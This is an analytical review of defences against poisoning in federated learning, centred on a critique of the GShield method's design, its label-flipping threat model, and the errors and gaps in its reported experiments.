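FLTrust does not need a majority of clients to be honest, because its standard does not come from them. A digit-recognition model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4% with fewer than 100 clean examples and 60% of clients malicious, even though the attackers knew the defence. Plain averaging had the same error rate without an attack. In the same study, an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%.

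But the server's data must resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label examples, and mention that Google has employees type on its keyboard to produce clean text. This is harder for hospitals, whose patient records are the reason they use federated learning.

| Method | What it favours | Main assumption | Malicious share it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle value of each parameter | Honest clients have similar data | Under 50% |
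| Trimmed mean | Values away from both extremes | The server trims at least as many values at each end as there are attackers | Under 50% |
| Krum | The update closest to its neighbours | Similar data, and a known maximum number of attackers | Just under 50% |
| FoolsGold | Updates unlike any others | Honest clients differ more than attackers do | No fixed limit, but weak against a lone attacker |
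| FLAME | A dense group containing the majority | Honest clients point in similar directions | Under 50% |
| FLTrust | Updates in the same direction as the server's | The server has clean, representative data | No fixed limit |

### Honest clients that look like attackers

A client with a rare class of data can send the same update as a label flipper. Suppose the shared model has seen very few foxes. When it sees one, it gives "dog" a probability of 0.7, "cat" 0.2 and "fox" 0.1. An honest client labels this picture correctly as a fox. Meanwhile, an attacker has a picture of a dog that gets the same three probabilities, and also labels it as a fox. The last-layer formula from the discussion of label flipping gives these changes, again leaving out the learning rate:

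| Client | Picture | Label | Dog output | Cat output | Fox output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Dog | Dog | +0.3 h | −0.2 h | −0.1 h |
| Honest, with a rare class | Fox | Fox | −0.7 h | −0.2 h | +0.9 h |
| Attacker | Dog | Fox | −0.7 h | −0.2 h | +0.9 h |

Only the features $h$ can distinguish the honest fox photographer from the attacker, and these are probably similar because the model confuses the two animals. If the features are the same for all three pictures, both clients have a cosine similarity of −0.60 with the typical client.

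In a federation of the fox photographer and four typical clients, the median and the trimmed mean both lower the "fox" output by 0.1 h, Krum selects a typical client, and FLAME rejects the photographer's update. FLTrust gives the photographer a score of zero unless the server's own data include foxes. In each case the model does not learn to recognise foxes. FoolsGold would keep the photographer's update, but it would also keep a lone attacker's, and it might treat two fox photographers as sybils.

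Wang and colleagues observed the same failure when Krum never selected the clients with correctly labelled Southwest planes. *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) notes that honest updates from non-IID data can look more divergent than malicious ones, so its system tests what the updates do. The server blends updates from several clients into trial models, and other clients act as validators, reporting how each trial model changes the loss on each class in their own data. A validator with fox pictures could then confirm that the photographer's update helps. But validators can lie, so the server also has to filter their reports.

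### Small biases that pass the filter

Every filter has to accept some variation, and an attacker can stay within the accepted range. In the five-client example, the trimmed mean was 0.97 instead of 1.0 because the server removed an honest 1.1 along with the −6. The result would have been the same if the attacker had sent 0.9, which an honest client also sent.

Suppose a filter accepts 25 clients, and five of them each push a parameter 0.1 too high. The average moves by 5 × 0.1 / 25 = 0.02 per round. What happens next depends on how strongly the honest clients push back. If $e_t$ is the error in round $t$, $b$ is the attackers' push and $c$ is the share of the error that honest training removes per round, then

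$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + b .$$

The error stops growing when it reaches $b/c$. If the update from each of the 20 honest clients would correct a tenth of the error, the average correction $c$ is 0.08, and the error settles at 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25. If the honest clients have no data that depend on this parameter, $c$ is zero and the error reaches 2 after 100 rounds. If each honest client's update would correct only a thousandth of the error, the error still reaches about 1.9 after 100 rounds.

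Honest training therefore protects common classes well, but the bias accumulates on rare inputs such as the Southwest planes. According to Fung and colleagues, attackers succeed if they have more influence on a class than all the honest clients who hold examples of it.

Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for FLTrust. For any number of malicious clients, they bound the trained model's distance from the best model by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks every round and one that remains. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, one training step per round, and clean data from the same source as the clients' data. The remaining term grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of clean examples, so the proof guarantees very little for a model with a million parameters and 100 clean examples.

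Small errors in many parameters also add up. An error of 0.02 in each parameter of the 1,663,370-parameter network that McMahan and colleagues used would move the model a distance of about 26. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) explains that, without strong assumptions about the honest gradients, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters. More complex estimators avoid this growth.

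Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, measured the damage from "A Little Is Enough", an attack that makes small changes to plausible updates. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with 20 clients, and the malicious ones switched between honest and poisoned updates. The table gives the model's accuracy:

| Method | No attack | Up to 2 malicious clients | Up to 12 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
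| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |

With two malicious clients, the median and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than no filter. Krum resisted the attack much better, but when there was no attack, Krum lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and the median by almost 20. FLTrust did poorly with 12 malicious clients, although it had been reliable in the original tests with the same share of malicious clients. Those tests used other attacks, and the 4% error rate was for handwritten digits, which are easier to classify.

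### Using client history

*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) compares each client's update $u_t$ with that client's previous update instead of with other clients' updates. An honest client with unusual data, such as a fox photographer, sends updates that are unusual in the same way every round, while many model-poisoning attacks recalculate their updates each round and keep changing direction.

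Each client starts with a trust score of 1. After every round, the server calculates how much the client's update has changed and lowers the score accordingly:

$$d = 1 - \cos(u_t, u_{t-1}) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad T_t = \max(0,\ T_{t-1} - 0.1\,d).$$

If the cosine similarity is negative, the client's score immediately drops to zero and the server excludes the client. The server then looks for gaps between groups of scores and averages only the updates from the highest-scoring group.

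Gangwal and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and six model-poisoning attacks. Accuracy stayed above 82% on MNIST and 60% on Fashion-MNIST, close to the 83.8% and 61.3% that plain averaging achieved without an attack. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 clean examples to match that accuracy on MNIST, over three times as many as a typical client had. However, 83.8% is low for MNIST, where plain averaging reached 99.4% in the *EnCAgg* tests. The models were probably far from fully trained, so the results may not apply to later stages of training.

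Because the scores can only fall, a client that takes part in all 50 rounds reaches zero if $d$ averages 0.2, so a longer run would need a smaller penalty. The method also needs clients that the server can recognise from round to round, such as hospitals.

The method has a more basic weakness against label flipping, because a client that trains on the same false labels every round sends consistent updates. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that these updates look benign to KeTS. They suggest adding the median or the trimmed mean to deal with data poisoning, but doing so would bring back the problem of honest outliers.

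### Clustering around known honest clients

Zhang, Yang and colleagues' method, EnCAgg, starts with a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It reduces all the updates to the two directions in which they vary most and looks for a dense cluster near the known clients' updates. The distance between two of these known updates determines how close together the members of a cluster must be. Updates in the cluster must also lie within a fixed distance of a known honest client's update, so that attackers cannot form a chain of updates leading away from it.

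A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the cluster to recover honest outliers. A second round of clustering includes these points, which can link the cluster to an honest update just outside it. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the cluster.

Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, EnCAgg reached 81.0% accuracy with up to two malicious clients and 80.7% with up to 12, compared with 81.6% without an attack. The researchers also designed an attack that hides its changes in directions the two-dimensional view leaves out. With 60% malicious clients, EnCAgg reached 94.7% accuracy under this attack, compared with 76.1% for FLTrust, the next best method.

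The results are strong, but knowing some honest clients is a big advantage that most competing methods lacked. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of averaging only the clients known to be honest. In a test on news recommendations, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, while skipping the reduction to two dimensions lowered it by about 0.7.

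The paper's proof that training converges with any share of malicious clients also requires the combined honest gradient to be large enough to outweigh the bias of any malicious updates that remain in the cluster. This condition is easiest to meet early in training. Near the end, honest gradients largely cancel out while the differences between clients persist, so even a small remaining bias can keep the model from reaching its best state.

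## How GShield accepts or rejects an update

GShield, which Sameera and colleagues published in December 2025, works in two phases. In the first few rounds, called the safe rounds, the server assumes that no client is malicious and measures how similar the clients' updates are to one another. It then builds a benign profile from the average similarity and the typical deviation from it. In every later round, the server rejects updates whose similarity score is too far from that average.

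The method runs entirely on the server, and clients train as usual. It keeps no history of individual clients, so they do not need to take part regularly.

### The threat model

Sameera and colleagues assume an honest server and one or more attackers who control some of the clients. The attackers use targeted label flipping. They relabel their own source-class examples as the target class, then train normally and send the resulting updates.

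This threat model excludes attackers who edit the update itself. GShield checks only the direction of the last layer's part of an update. It does not limit the update's length or examine the earlier layers, so an attacker who could edit the update might enlarge a normal-looking one a hundredfold or hide the damage in an earlier layer. Sameera and colleagues leave model replacement, backdoors, and attackers who collude or adapt to the defence for future work.

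GShield also aims to remove "low-quality" updates from honest clients. Sameera and colleagues do not define low quality separately from being an outlier, so the term could cover updates from a client with rare but correct data, such as the fox photographer.

### Building the profile

In each safe round, the server does the following:

1. It sends the current model to a random selection of clients, which train it and return their updates.
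2. It extracts the last layer's part of each update, where label flipping leaves its clearest trace.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between every two clients and enters the results in a matrix with one row and one column per client.
4. It divides the clients into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method.
5. It treats the densest group as honest and uses only that group's updates to improve the model.
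6. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that group.

With 25 clients in a round, as in GShield's tests, there are 300 pairs to compare. A made-up matrix for four clients shows how this works:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| **B** | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| **C** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| **D** | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 |

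K-means treats each row as a point and searches for two centres so that every point is as close as possible to one of them. Here it puts A, B and C in one group and D in the other. The three pairs in the first group have similarities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Client D does not affect the model or the profile in this round.

After the last safe round, the server averages the recorded means to get $\mu$ and the recorded standard deviations to get $\sigma$. These two numbers define a Gaussian, or bell curve, which serves as the benign profile for the rest of training.

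### Testing later updates

In each later round, the server gives client $i$ a similarity score $\mathrm{sim}_i$ and calculates

$$d_i = \frac{|\mathrm{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma}.$$

GShield accepts the update if $d_i$ is no larger than a threshold $z_\alpha$. Sameera and colleagues call $d_i$ a Mahalanobis distance, which for a single score is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. With a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a threshold of 1.96, the server accepts scores from 0.702 to 0.898. An honest client with unusual data scores 0.68, which is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the server rejects its update. A malicious client scores 0.75, which is one standard deviation from the mean, so the server accepts its update. If honest scores follow the Gaussian exactly, 5% of them fall outside the range,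 so the server rejects about 1 of 25 honest clients per round.

GShield could reject the same honest client round after round, because a client's score depends partly on its data. The model would then learn little from that client.

Sameera and colleagues do not state what threshold they used. Its value determines how the server trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Accepted scores | Honest clients rejected, out of 25 | Honest client at 0.68 | Malicious client at 0.75 |
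|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.755 to 0.845 | 9.2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1.645 | 0.718 to 0.882 | 2.5 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1.96 | 0.702 to 0.898 | 1.25 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 3 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.07 | Accepted | Accepted |

No threshold sorts both clients correctly, because the malicious one is closer to the mean. The test also has an upper limit, so the server rejects clients that are unusually similar to the others. This could catch several attackers who send nearly identical updates, but it could also exclude honest clients with very typical data.

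### What the description leaves open

With 25 clients, each one has 24 similarities. Sameera and colleagues do not explain how the server turns these into a single score for the client, which is the most important missing detail.

A client's score could be its average similarity to every other client in the round, but then attackers would also lower the scores of honest clients. Suppose that two honest updates have a similarity of 0.80, two poisoned ones 0.95, and an honest and a poisoned one 0.40. With five attackers among 25 clients, each honest client scores 0.72 and each attacker 0.49, so a range of 0.702 to 0.898 accepts only the honest clients. With six attackers, the honest scores fall to 0.70, just below the range, and the server rejects everyone. The algorithm does not specify what happens to the model when a round has no accepted updates.

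The server could instead score each client by its average similarity to the densest group. Honest clients would keep their score of 0.80 if that group were honest. In this example, the attackers are more alike and form the densest group, so honest clients would score 0.40 and attackers 0.95, both outside the accepted range.

*FL-Defender* (2022), an earlier method that also starts from the similarities between last-layer gradients, does define a score. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each client's row of similarities to two numbers, takes the median of these pairs as the centre, and scores each client by the cosine similarity between its pair and the centre. The server adds up each client's scores over the rounds and gives no weight to clients whose totals are in the lowest quarter, so it excludes some honest clients even when there is no attack.

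If the server calculates the standard deviation from individual pairs but then tests each client's average over 24 pairs, honest scores will vary less than the profile predicts. The server would reject fewer honest clients than expected, but it would also accept more attackers.

It is also unclear whether the profile is one Gaussian or several. Sameera and colleagues describe it as a Gaussian mixture model, which combines several bell curves, but their algorithm fits only one, and the test uses a single mean and deviation. If honest clients formed two groups, with scores around 0.80 and 0.50, a mixture could accept both, while a single Gaussian centred on 0.80 would reject the second.

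In GShield's threat model, clients train for a fixed number of passes through their data, but in its algorithm they calculate a gradient at the model they received. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared honest updates under both approaches. When clients took one training step per round, the similarities between their updates varied widely and many were negative, even with IID data. After several steps on IID data, the updates pointed in almost the same direction, though they were less alike on non-IID data. If GShield uses single gradients, the deviation in its profile may be so large that the test excludes very little.

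### Whether the safe rounds are clean

GShield cannot check that the safe rounds are free of attackers. Sameera and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by adding malicious clients only after the last safe round, but a real attacker could start in the first round.

An attacker would gain little against GShield by behaving honestly at first and attacking later. *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who do this to build up trust that they exploit late in training. GShield keeps no trust scores, so honest behavior in the safe rounds only helps the server build an accurate profile.

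An early attack could do lasting harm. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model recovers if label flipping stops early enough, but GShield's server never recalculates its profile, so any errors in it remain. If the server mistakes a group of attackers with similarities of about 0.95 for the honest group during the safe rounds, the mean will be near 0.95. Honest clients scoring around 0.80 could then fail the test for the rest of training, while the attackers pass.

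### Whether the chosen group is honest

If the safe rounds are clean, every client is honest. K-means still divides the clients into two groups, and the server discards one, losing honest updates. Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME's clustering to avoid this loss.

The split also makes the profile too narrow. Suppose honest scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the server keeps only the clients in the upper half. Their scores have a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so the accepted range becomes about 0.78 to 0.90. In later rounds, about nine of 25 honest clients (37%) would fail the test, compared with one if the profile had included all honest clients. Real groups will not split exactly at the middle score, because k-means uses whole rows of the matrix rather than single scores, but a profile based on the most similar clients will tend to underestimate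 how much honest clients vary.

If attackers are present in the safe rounds, the result depends on which group the server chooses. Sameera and colleagues describe the chosen group as both the largest and the densest, but one group can be larger and the other denser. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) also uses k-means with two groups, but it treats a smaller or denser group as suspicious. In its experiments, the attackers' updates were more alike than the honest ones. FoolsGold and *FedGraph* (2026), which defends against backdoors in language model fine-tuning, also rely on attackers' updates being more alike.

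Choosing the larger group is less safe than it seems because random selection can give attackers a temporary majority, as *DROP* (2025) points out. If 20 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks 25, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 7% of rounds. If it picks only five, this happens in 31% of rounds. With 12 malicious clients, about the largest number in GShield's tests, attackers can never be a majority of 25. To handle bad draws, *DROP* gives each client a reputation that builds up over many rounds. GShield averages over the safe rounds, which reduces the effect of one bad draw but does not remove it.

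### Whether poisoned updates score differently

The 2022 label-flipping study measured how much false labels change an update. One client trained on IID CIFAR-10 images twice, first with correct labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. The angles between the two updates, and the corresponding cosine similarities, were:

| Part of the update | Angle | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.41° | Almost 1 |
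| Last layer | 69° | 0.36 |
| Last layer, cat and dog outputs only | 115° | −0.42 |
| Last layer, all other outputs | 18° | 0.95 |

This supports GShield's choice of the last layer, since the full updates were almost identical. But it also shows that most of the difference comes from two classes, while GShield uses the parameters for all classes. With ten classes, the eight not under attack make the poisoned update look more normal.

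Separating the updates was much harder when the data were non-IID. In a test with 20 clients, six of them malicious, the study found that last-layer gradients no longer distinguished attackers clearly, although the parameters for the two attacked classes still distinguished them fairly well. *FL-Defender* had the same difficulty with last-layer gradients but could separate label flippers using the similarities between clients. GShield also clusters similarities rather than gradients, so it may share this advantage.

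In the most extreme case, each client had examples of only one digit, and four clients relabelled their 7s as 1s. Their updates were very close to those of honest clients with real 1s, because both groups were training the model to answer "1". A filter that accepts the honest clients may have to accept the attackers too.

An attacker can also relabel fewer examples to look more honest, but this weakens the attack. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested attackers who relabelled pictures of circles as donuts. When they relabelled 2.2% of the circles in the federation, a model trained with plain averaging mistook 0.6% of test circles for donuts. Relabelling 64.3% raised this to 12.6%. *FedGraph* reports a similar trade-off for backdoors. With more poisoned examples, the average success rate under plain averaging rose from 38% to 75%, but the defence also caught more of the attackers.

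The malicious client at 0.75 in the earlier example may therefore do little damage in a single round, but a small bias can build up if the filter accepts the client's updates every round.

### Whether the profile stays valid

GShield learns its profile while the model is still changing quickly, then uses that profile until training ends. The experiments used 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds out of 50 or 100.

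Honest updates can become much less alike during training. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured this on four image and text tasks, with 50 clients per round and no attackers. Under federated averaging, the average similarity between two clients' updates fell close to zero within a few rounds. If the last layer behaved the same way, a profile centred on 0.80 would soon exclude every honest client. However, the measurements covered all layers, and the last layer's similarities may fall less because its parameters relate directly to the classes the clients share.

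GShield is more sensitive to such changes because it averages the means and deviations of separate rounds. Suppose the mean similarity is 0.90 in one safe round and 0.70 in the next, with a deviation of 0.05 in both. The profile then has a mean of 0.80 and a deviation of 0.05, and about half of the honest clients in each round would fail the test. Pooling the scores from both rounds would give a deviation of about 0.11 and an accepted range of 0.58 to 1, which would include nearly all the honest clients but also an attacker who scores 0.60.

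Che and colleagues argue that many filters stop working late in training, a problem they call "late-stage failure". They tested Multi-Krum with 20% of clients relabelling cats as dogs. The defence failed after about 20 rounds, and the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average over the next 30 rounds. They explain that all updates shrink as the model approaches its final state, so the distances between honest and poisoned updates shrink too.

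This explanation does not apply directly to GShield, because cosine similarity does not depend on the length of an update. The 2022 label-flipping study also found that the last-layer gradients for the two attacked classes remained larger than those for other classes throughout training. Late in training, GShield's bigger problem may be rejecting honest clients. Once the model has learned most of what their data has in common, their remaining updates mainly reflect differences in their data and random batches, so their similarity scores may fall below the accepted range.

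Secure-CHG responds by switching late in training to a method that also uses a measure of how badly the current model fits each client's data. But clients report this number themselves, so a malicious client could lie about it. FLAME recalculates its limits every round. Sameera and colleagues suggest, as future work, updating GShield's profile during training. This would help the server keep up with changes in honest clients' updates, but an attacker whose updates pass the test could then gradually shift the profile.

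### Clean rounds instead of clean data

Sameera and colleagues write that GShield needs no auxiliary dataset, no knowledge of the share of attackers and no assumptions about how clients' data are distributed. They are right about the share of attackers, since GShield, unlike Krum or the trimmed mean, has no setting for the number of attackers. Their claim about data distributions is weaker, because the test works as intended only if honest clients' scores form a single, stable bell curve.

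GShield looks for outliers without needing a dataset on the server, because it gets its standard of comparison from clean early rounds. *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025), an earlier defence with the same first author, used a validation dataset instead. The server tested each client's model on that dataset, fitted a Weibull distribution (a flexible curve that need not be symmetrical) to the results, and removed the outliers.

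Clean rounds may be harder to obtain than clean data. FLTrust worked with fewer than 100 clean examples in one test, few enough for a person to check by hand. Ten safe rounds with 25 clients involve 250 updates, and the server cannot see the data behind them. But the server's examples have to resemble the clients' private data, which is why *FL-Defender* calls validation data impractical in federated learning.

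A group of hospitals could start with a few trusted members, or audit everyone's data before the safe rounds. But if the trusted hospitals have similar patients, the profile will be too narrow for hospitals that join later with different patients. In an open network of phones, the server usually cannot guarantee even one safe round.

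## What GShield's experiments show

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on four datasets, and in almost every test it protected the attacked class better than the four filters they compared it with. Its lead was large on the two network traffic datasets and small on the two image datasets.

### The set-up

They simulated 50 clients, 25 of which took part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious and flipped labels. (Some of these shares do not give whole numbers, since 5% of 50 is 2.5 clients.)

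The clients' data were non-IID, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. Sameera and colleagues cite Hsu and colleagues for this method but do not say whether they also divided α among the classes, as Hsu and colleagues did. Dividing α makes the split much more uneven. With ten equally common classes, it spreads each class about as unevenly as if only seven of the 50 clients held any of it, compared with about 20 clients if α is not divided.

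Two of the datasets describe network traffic. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains normal traffic and simulated attacks. CIC-Darknet2020 contains traffic sent through the anonymity network Tor and through virtual private networks, along with ordinary traffic from the same applications. Sameera and colleagues call both intrusion datasets, but the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Darknet 2020*, which introduces the second, presents it as a dataset for classifying traffic. The image datasets are Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST-Digits, which contains handwritten digits.

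Without an attack, the models stopped improving after about 50 rounds, so training lasted 50 rounds for images and 100 for traffic. The malicious clients joined after the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, which were safe rounds.

All the filters had the same attack-free start, but only GShield could use it, because Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME evaluate each round separately. FLTrust would have been a fairer comparison, since it also relies on something the server knows to be clean. In *Federated Art Chase*, FLTrust with 1,000 clean drawings cut the success rate of label flipping from 12.6% to 0.8%. Sameera and colleagues did not compare GShield with FLTrust or with any method designed for label flipping, such as *FL-Defender*.

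### Source-class recall

There are 60 combinations of dataset, safe rounds and malicious share. The table gives the recall in 12 of them, in percent:

| Dataset | Safe rounds | Malicious | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 5 | 5% | 36.1 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 5 | 10% | 60.2 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 74.8 | 88.4 |
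| CIC-Darknet2020 | 5 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 15 | 25% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 62.3 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 5 | 5% | 86.3 | 84.2 | 67.8 | 85.3 | 91.1 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 5 | 25% | 54.0 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 83.7 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 15 | 25% | 57.7 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 58.1 | 91.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 15% | 91.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 25% | 80.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
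| Fashion-MNIST | 15 | 25% | 91.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| EMNIST-Digits | 5 | 25% | 86.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| EMNIST-Digits | 15 | 25% | 86.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 88.4 |

GShield had the highest recall in all 30 combinations on network traffic. Its average lead over the best of the other four filters was about 44 percentage points on CIC-Darknet2020, about 21 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, about 4 on EMNIST-Digits, and less than 1 on Fashion-MNIST. The trimmed mean beat GShield once, on Fashion-MNIST with five safe rounds and 15% malicious clients.

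Sameera and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of examples assigned to a class that really belong to it. Much of the damage doesn't show in this score. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with five safe rounds and 25% malicious clients, the model trained with Krum misclassified almost half of the source class but still had an F1 score of 0.975, compared with 0.981 for GShield.

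More safe rounds did not reliably help GShield, although Sameera and colleagues write that adding them improved the recall of all methods. On EMNIST-Digits, going from 5 to 15 safe rounds lowered GShield's recall at every malicious share, by almost 10 points at 25%. At the same share, recall fell by more than 14 points on CIC-Darknet2020 but rose by 7.5 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. One possible cause is that the clustering in the safe rounds discards honest clients. If those clients hold most of the source class, the model loses more training on that class with each added safe round. The differences may also be due to chance.

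### How much could be chance

On CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds, all five filters did better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, although doubling the number of attackers should not help a defence. Recall under the trimmed mean rose from 14.6% to 76.0%.

*Federated Art Chase* suggests an explanation. It used ten clients and drew a new set of malicious ones each time it changed their number. When five were malicious, they held only 21.4% of the circles, the source class that the attack relabelled, and the attack had no effect on a model trained with plain averaging. It worked with three malicious clients, who held most of the circles. The attack's success depended on the share of source-class examples with false labels rather than the number of attackers. In GShield's tests, the two or three malicious clients in the 5% setting may have held more of the source class than the five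 in the 10% setting. Sameera and colleagues do not report how many source-class examples the attackers relabelled, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

The trimmed mean also gave an odd result on the same dataset with 10% malicious clients. Recall was 76.0% with 5 safe rounds, 75.7% with 10 and 40.2% with 15. The trimmed mean doesn't use information from earlier rounds, so adding safe rounds should only delay the attack and make it slightly weaker. The 36-point drop probably comes from which clients were malicious or how the data was divided.

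Tolpegin and colleagues handled this problem by repeating each of their main experiments ten times with different malicious clients and averaging the results. Sameera and colleagues mention no repeated runs and give no margins of error, so GShield's lead of less than a point on Fashion-MNIST is too small to mean much. Its lead on CIC-Darknet2020 with 20% or 25% malicious clients was between 60 and 82 points in all six combinations, which is much harder to explain by chance. But the six are not independent tests if they all used the same division of the data.

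### Averages over the whole run

The recall figures for Fashion-MNIST are probably averages over all the training rounds, not the recall of the finished models. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so a single test of one model can only give a recall in steps of 0.1 points. The results with five safe rounds have three decimals, such as 94.456%, and all 25 are multiples of 0.002. Averaging 50 tests would give steps of that size, and training on images lasted 50 rounds. Averaging 50 repeated runs would too, but the paper would presumably mention them.

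An average over rounds is steadier than the final result alone, but it can hide a late collapse. A model with 97% recall for 45 rounds and 50% for the last five would average 92.3%, the same as GShield's score with 25% malicious clients. The average also includes the safe rounds, when there was no attack, so a filter's score can be higher with 15 safe rounds than with five.

The results for network traffic may also be averages. If so, the scores near zero on CIC-Darknet2020 mean that the models trained with the other four filters hardly ever recognised the source class, even before the attack. A recall of only 20% in the five safe rounds would alone have raised the average over 100 rounds to 1%, and all four filters scored below that. The attack would then have stopped the models from learning the class, which may be easier than making them forget it. The four scores were slightly higher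 with 15 safe rounds, as expected if the models had just begun to learn the class when the attack started.

### Claims that do not match the results

According to the paper's abstract, GShield improves accuracy on the targeted class by "43% to 65%". These numbers come from one of the 60 combinations, CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds and 5% malicious clients. GShield's recall there was 79.466%, 43.253 percentage points above FLAME and 64.884 above the trimmed mean. The body of the paper gives both differences to three decimals but attributes them to CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

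These figures are also differences in percentage points. GShield's recall was 119% higher than FLAME's and 445% higher than the trimmed mean's, so the abstract's wording understates this result. But the wording is too favourable as a summary of all the experiments, because GShield led the best rival by less than 6 points in half of the 60 combinations.

Several other statements disagree with the paper's own tables:

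| Statement in the text | Result in the tables |
|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 5 safe rounds, 25% malicious: GShield leads by about 76%, and the others are near zero | The others score 53% to 60%, and GShield leads by 24 to 31 points. The statement fits CIC-Darknet2020. |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 15 safe rounds, 15% malicious: recall of 91.213% | 86.213%. The higher figure belongs to 25% malicious. |
| CIC-Darknet2020, 5 safe rounds, 10% malicious: 5.4% above FLAME, the best rival | 13.6 points above FLAME and 8.4 above the median, which was the best rival |
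| CIC-Darknet2020, 15 safe rounds, 10% malicious: recall of 90.55%, about 1.6% above the next best | 87.6%, and 12.4 points above the next best |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 safe rounds, 25% malicious: an improvement of "about 412%" | 3.5 to 11.8 points |

The last claim is also impossible in relative terms, because the weakest rival already had a recall of 80.5%. The figure was probably "4–12%" before a dash went missing. The same slip would explain three other claimed improvements on Fashion-MNIST, of 23%, 24% and 13%, since 2–3%, 2–4% and 1–3% are close to the differences in the table. The table also gives FLAME an impossible recall of 887.77%.

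Most of these errors look like careless editing. Not all of them favour GShield, since two make its lead on CIC-Darknet2020 look smaller than it was. The 90.55% does not appear in the table for network traffic, so the text may describe an earlier set of experiments. The tables are the better source, but they also contain errors, such as 887.77%.

### Running time

GShield was faster than Krum and FLAME on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9 processor. These are the times in seconds, apparently for one round of filtering:

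| Method | CIC-Darknet2020 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.031 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| GShield | 0.120 | 0.138 | 0.355 | 0.250 |
| Krum | 0.372 | 0.216 | 0.705 | 0.659 |
| FLAME | 0.399 | 0.863 | 1.859 | 1.143 |

Krum and GShield both compare every pair of clients, but Krum compares whole updates and GShield compares only the last layer, which probably explains why GShield is faster. Its speed advantage should grow with larger models, though the tests did not include any. GShield took 40 times as long as the trimmed mean on CIC-Darknet2020, but this added only about 12 seconds over 100 rounds. The extra time would matter more in a large federation, because 250 clients per round form 31,125 pairs, about 100 times as many as the 300 in these tests.

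### Differential privacy

Sameera and colleagues also combined the filters with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an observer can hardly tell whether any one person's record was in the training data. In this test, 25% of clients were malicious and poisoned half of their local examples, and there were ten safe rounds. They plotted the results for three of the datasets and report that GShield learned faster than the other filters and did better throughout.

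Noise can make it harder to compare updates. If two updates have a cosine similarity of $c$ and each receives independent noise that is $r$ times as long as the update itself, their similarity drops to about

$$\frac{c}{1+r^2}.$$

If the noise added to each update is the same length as the update itself, similarities of 0.80 and 0.60 fall to 0.40 and 0.30. GShield can adjust to the lower level if the safe rounds contain the same noise, but the gap between the two scores still shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10.

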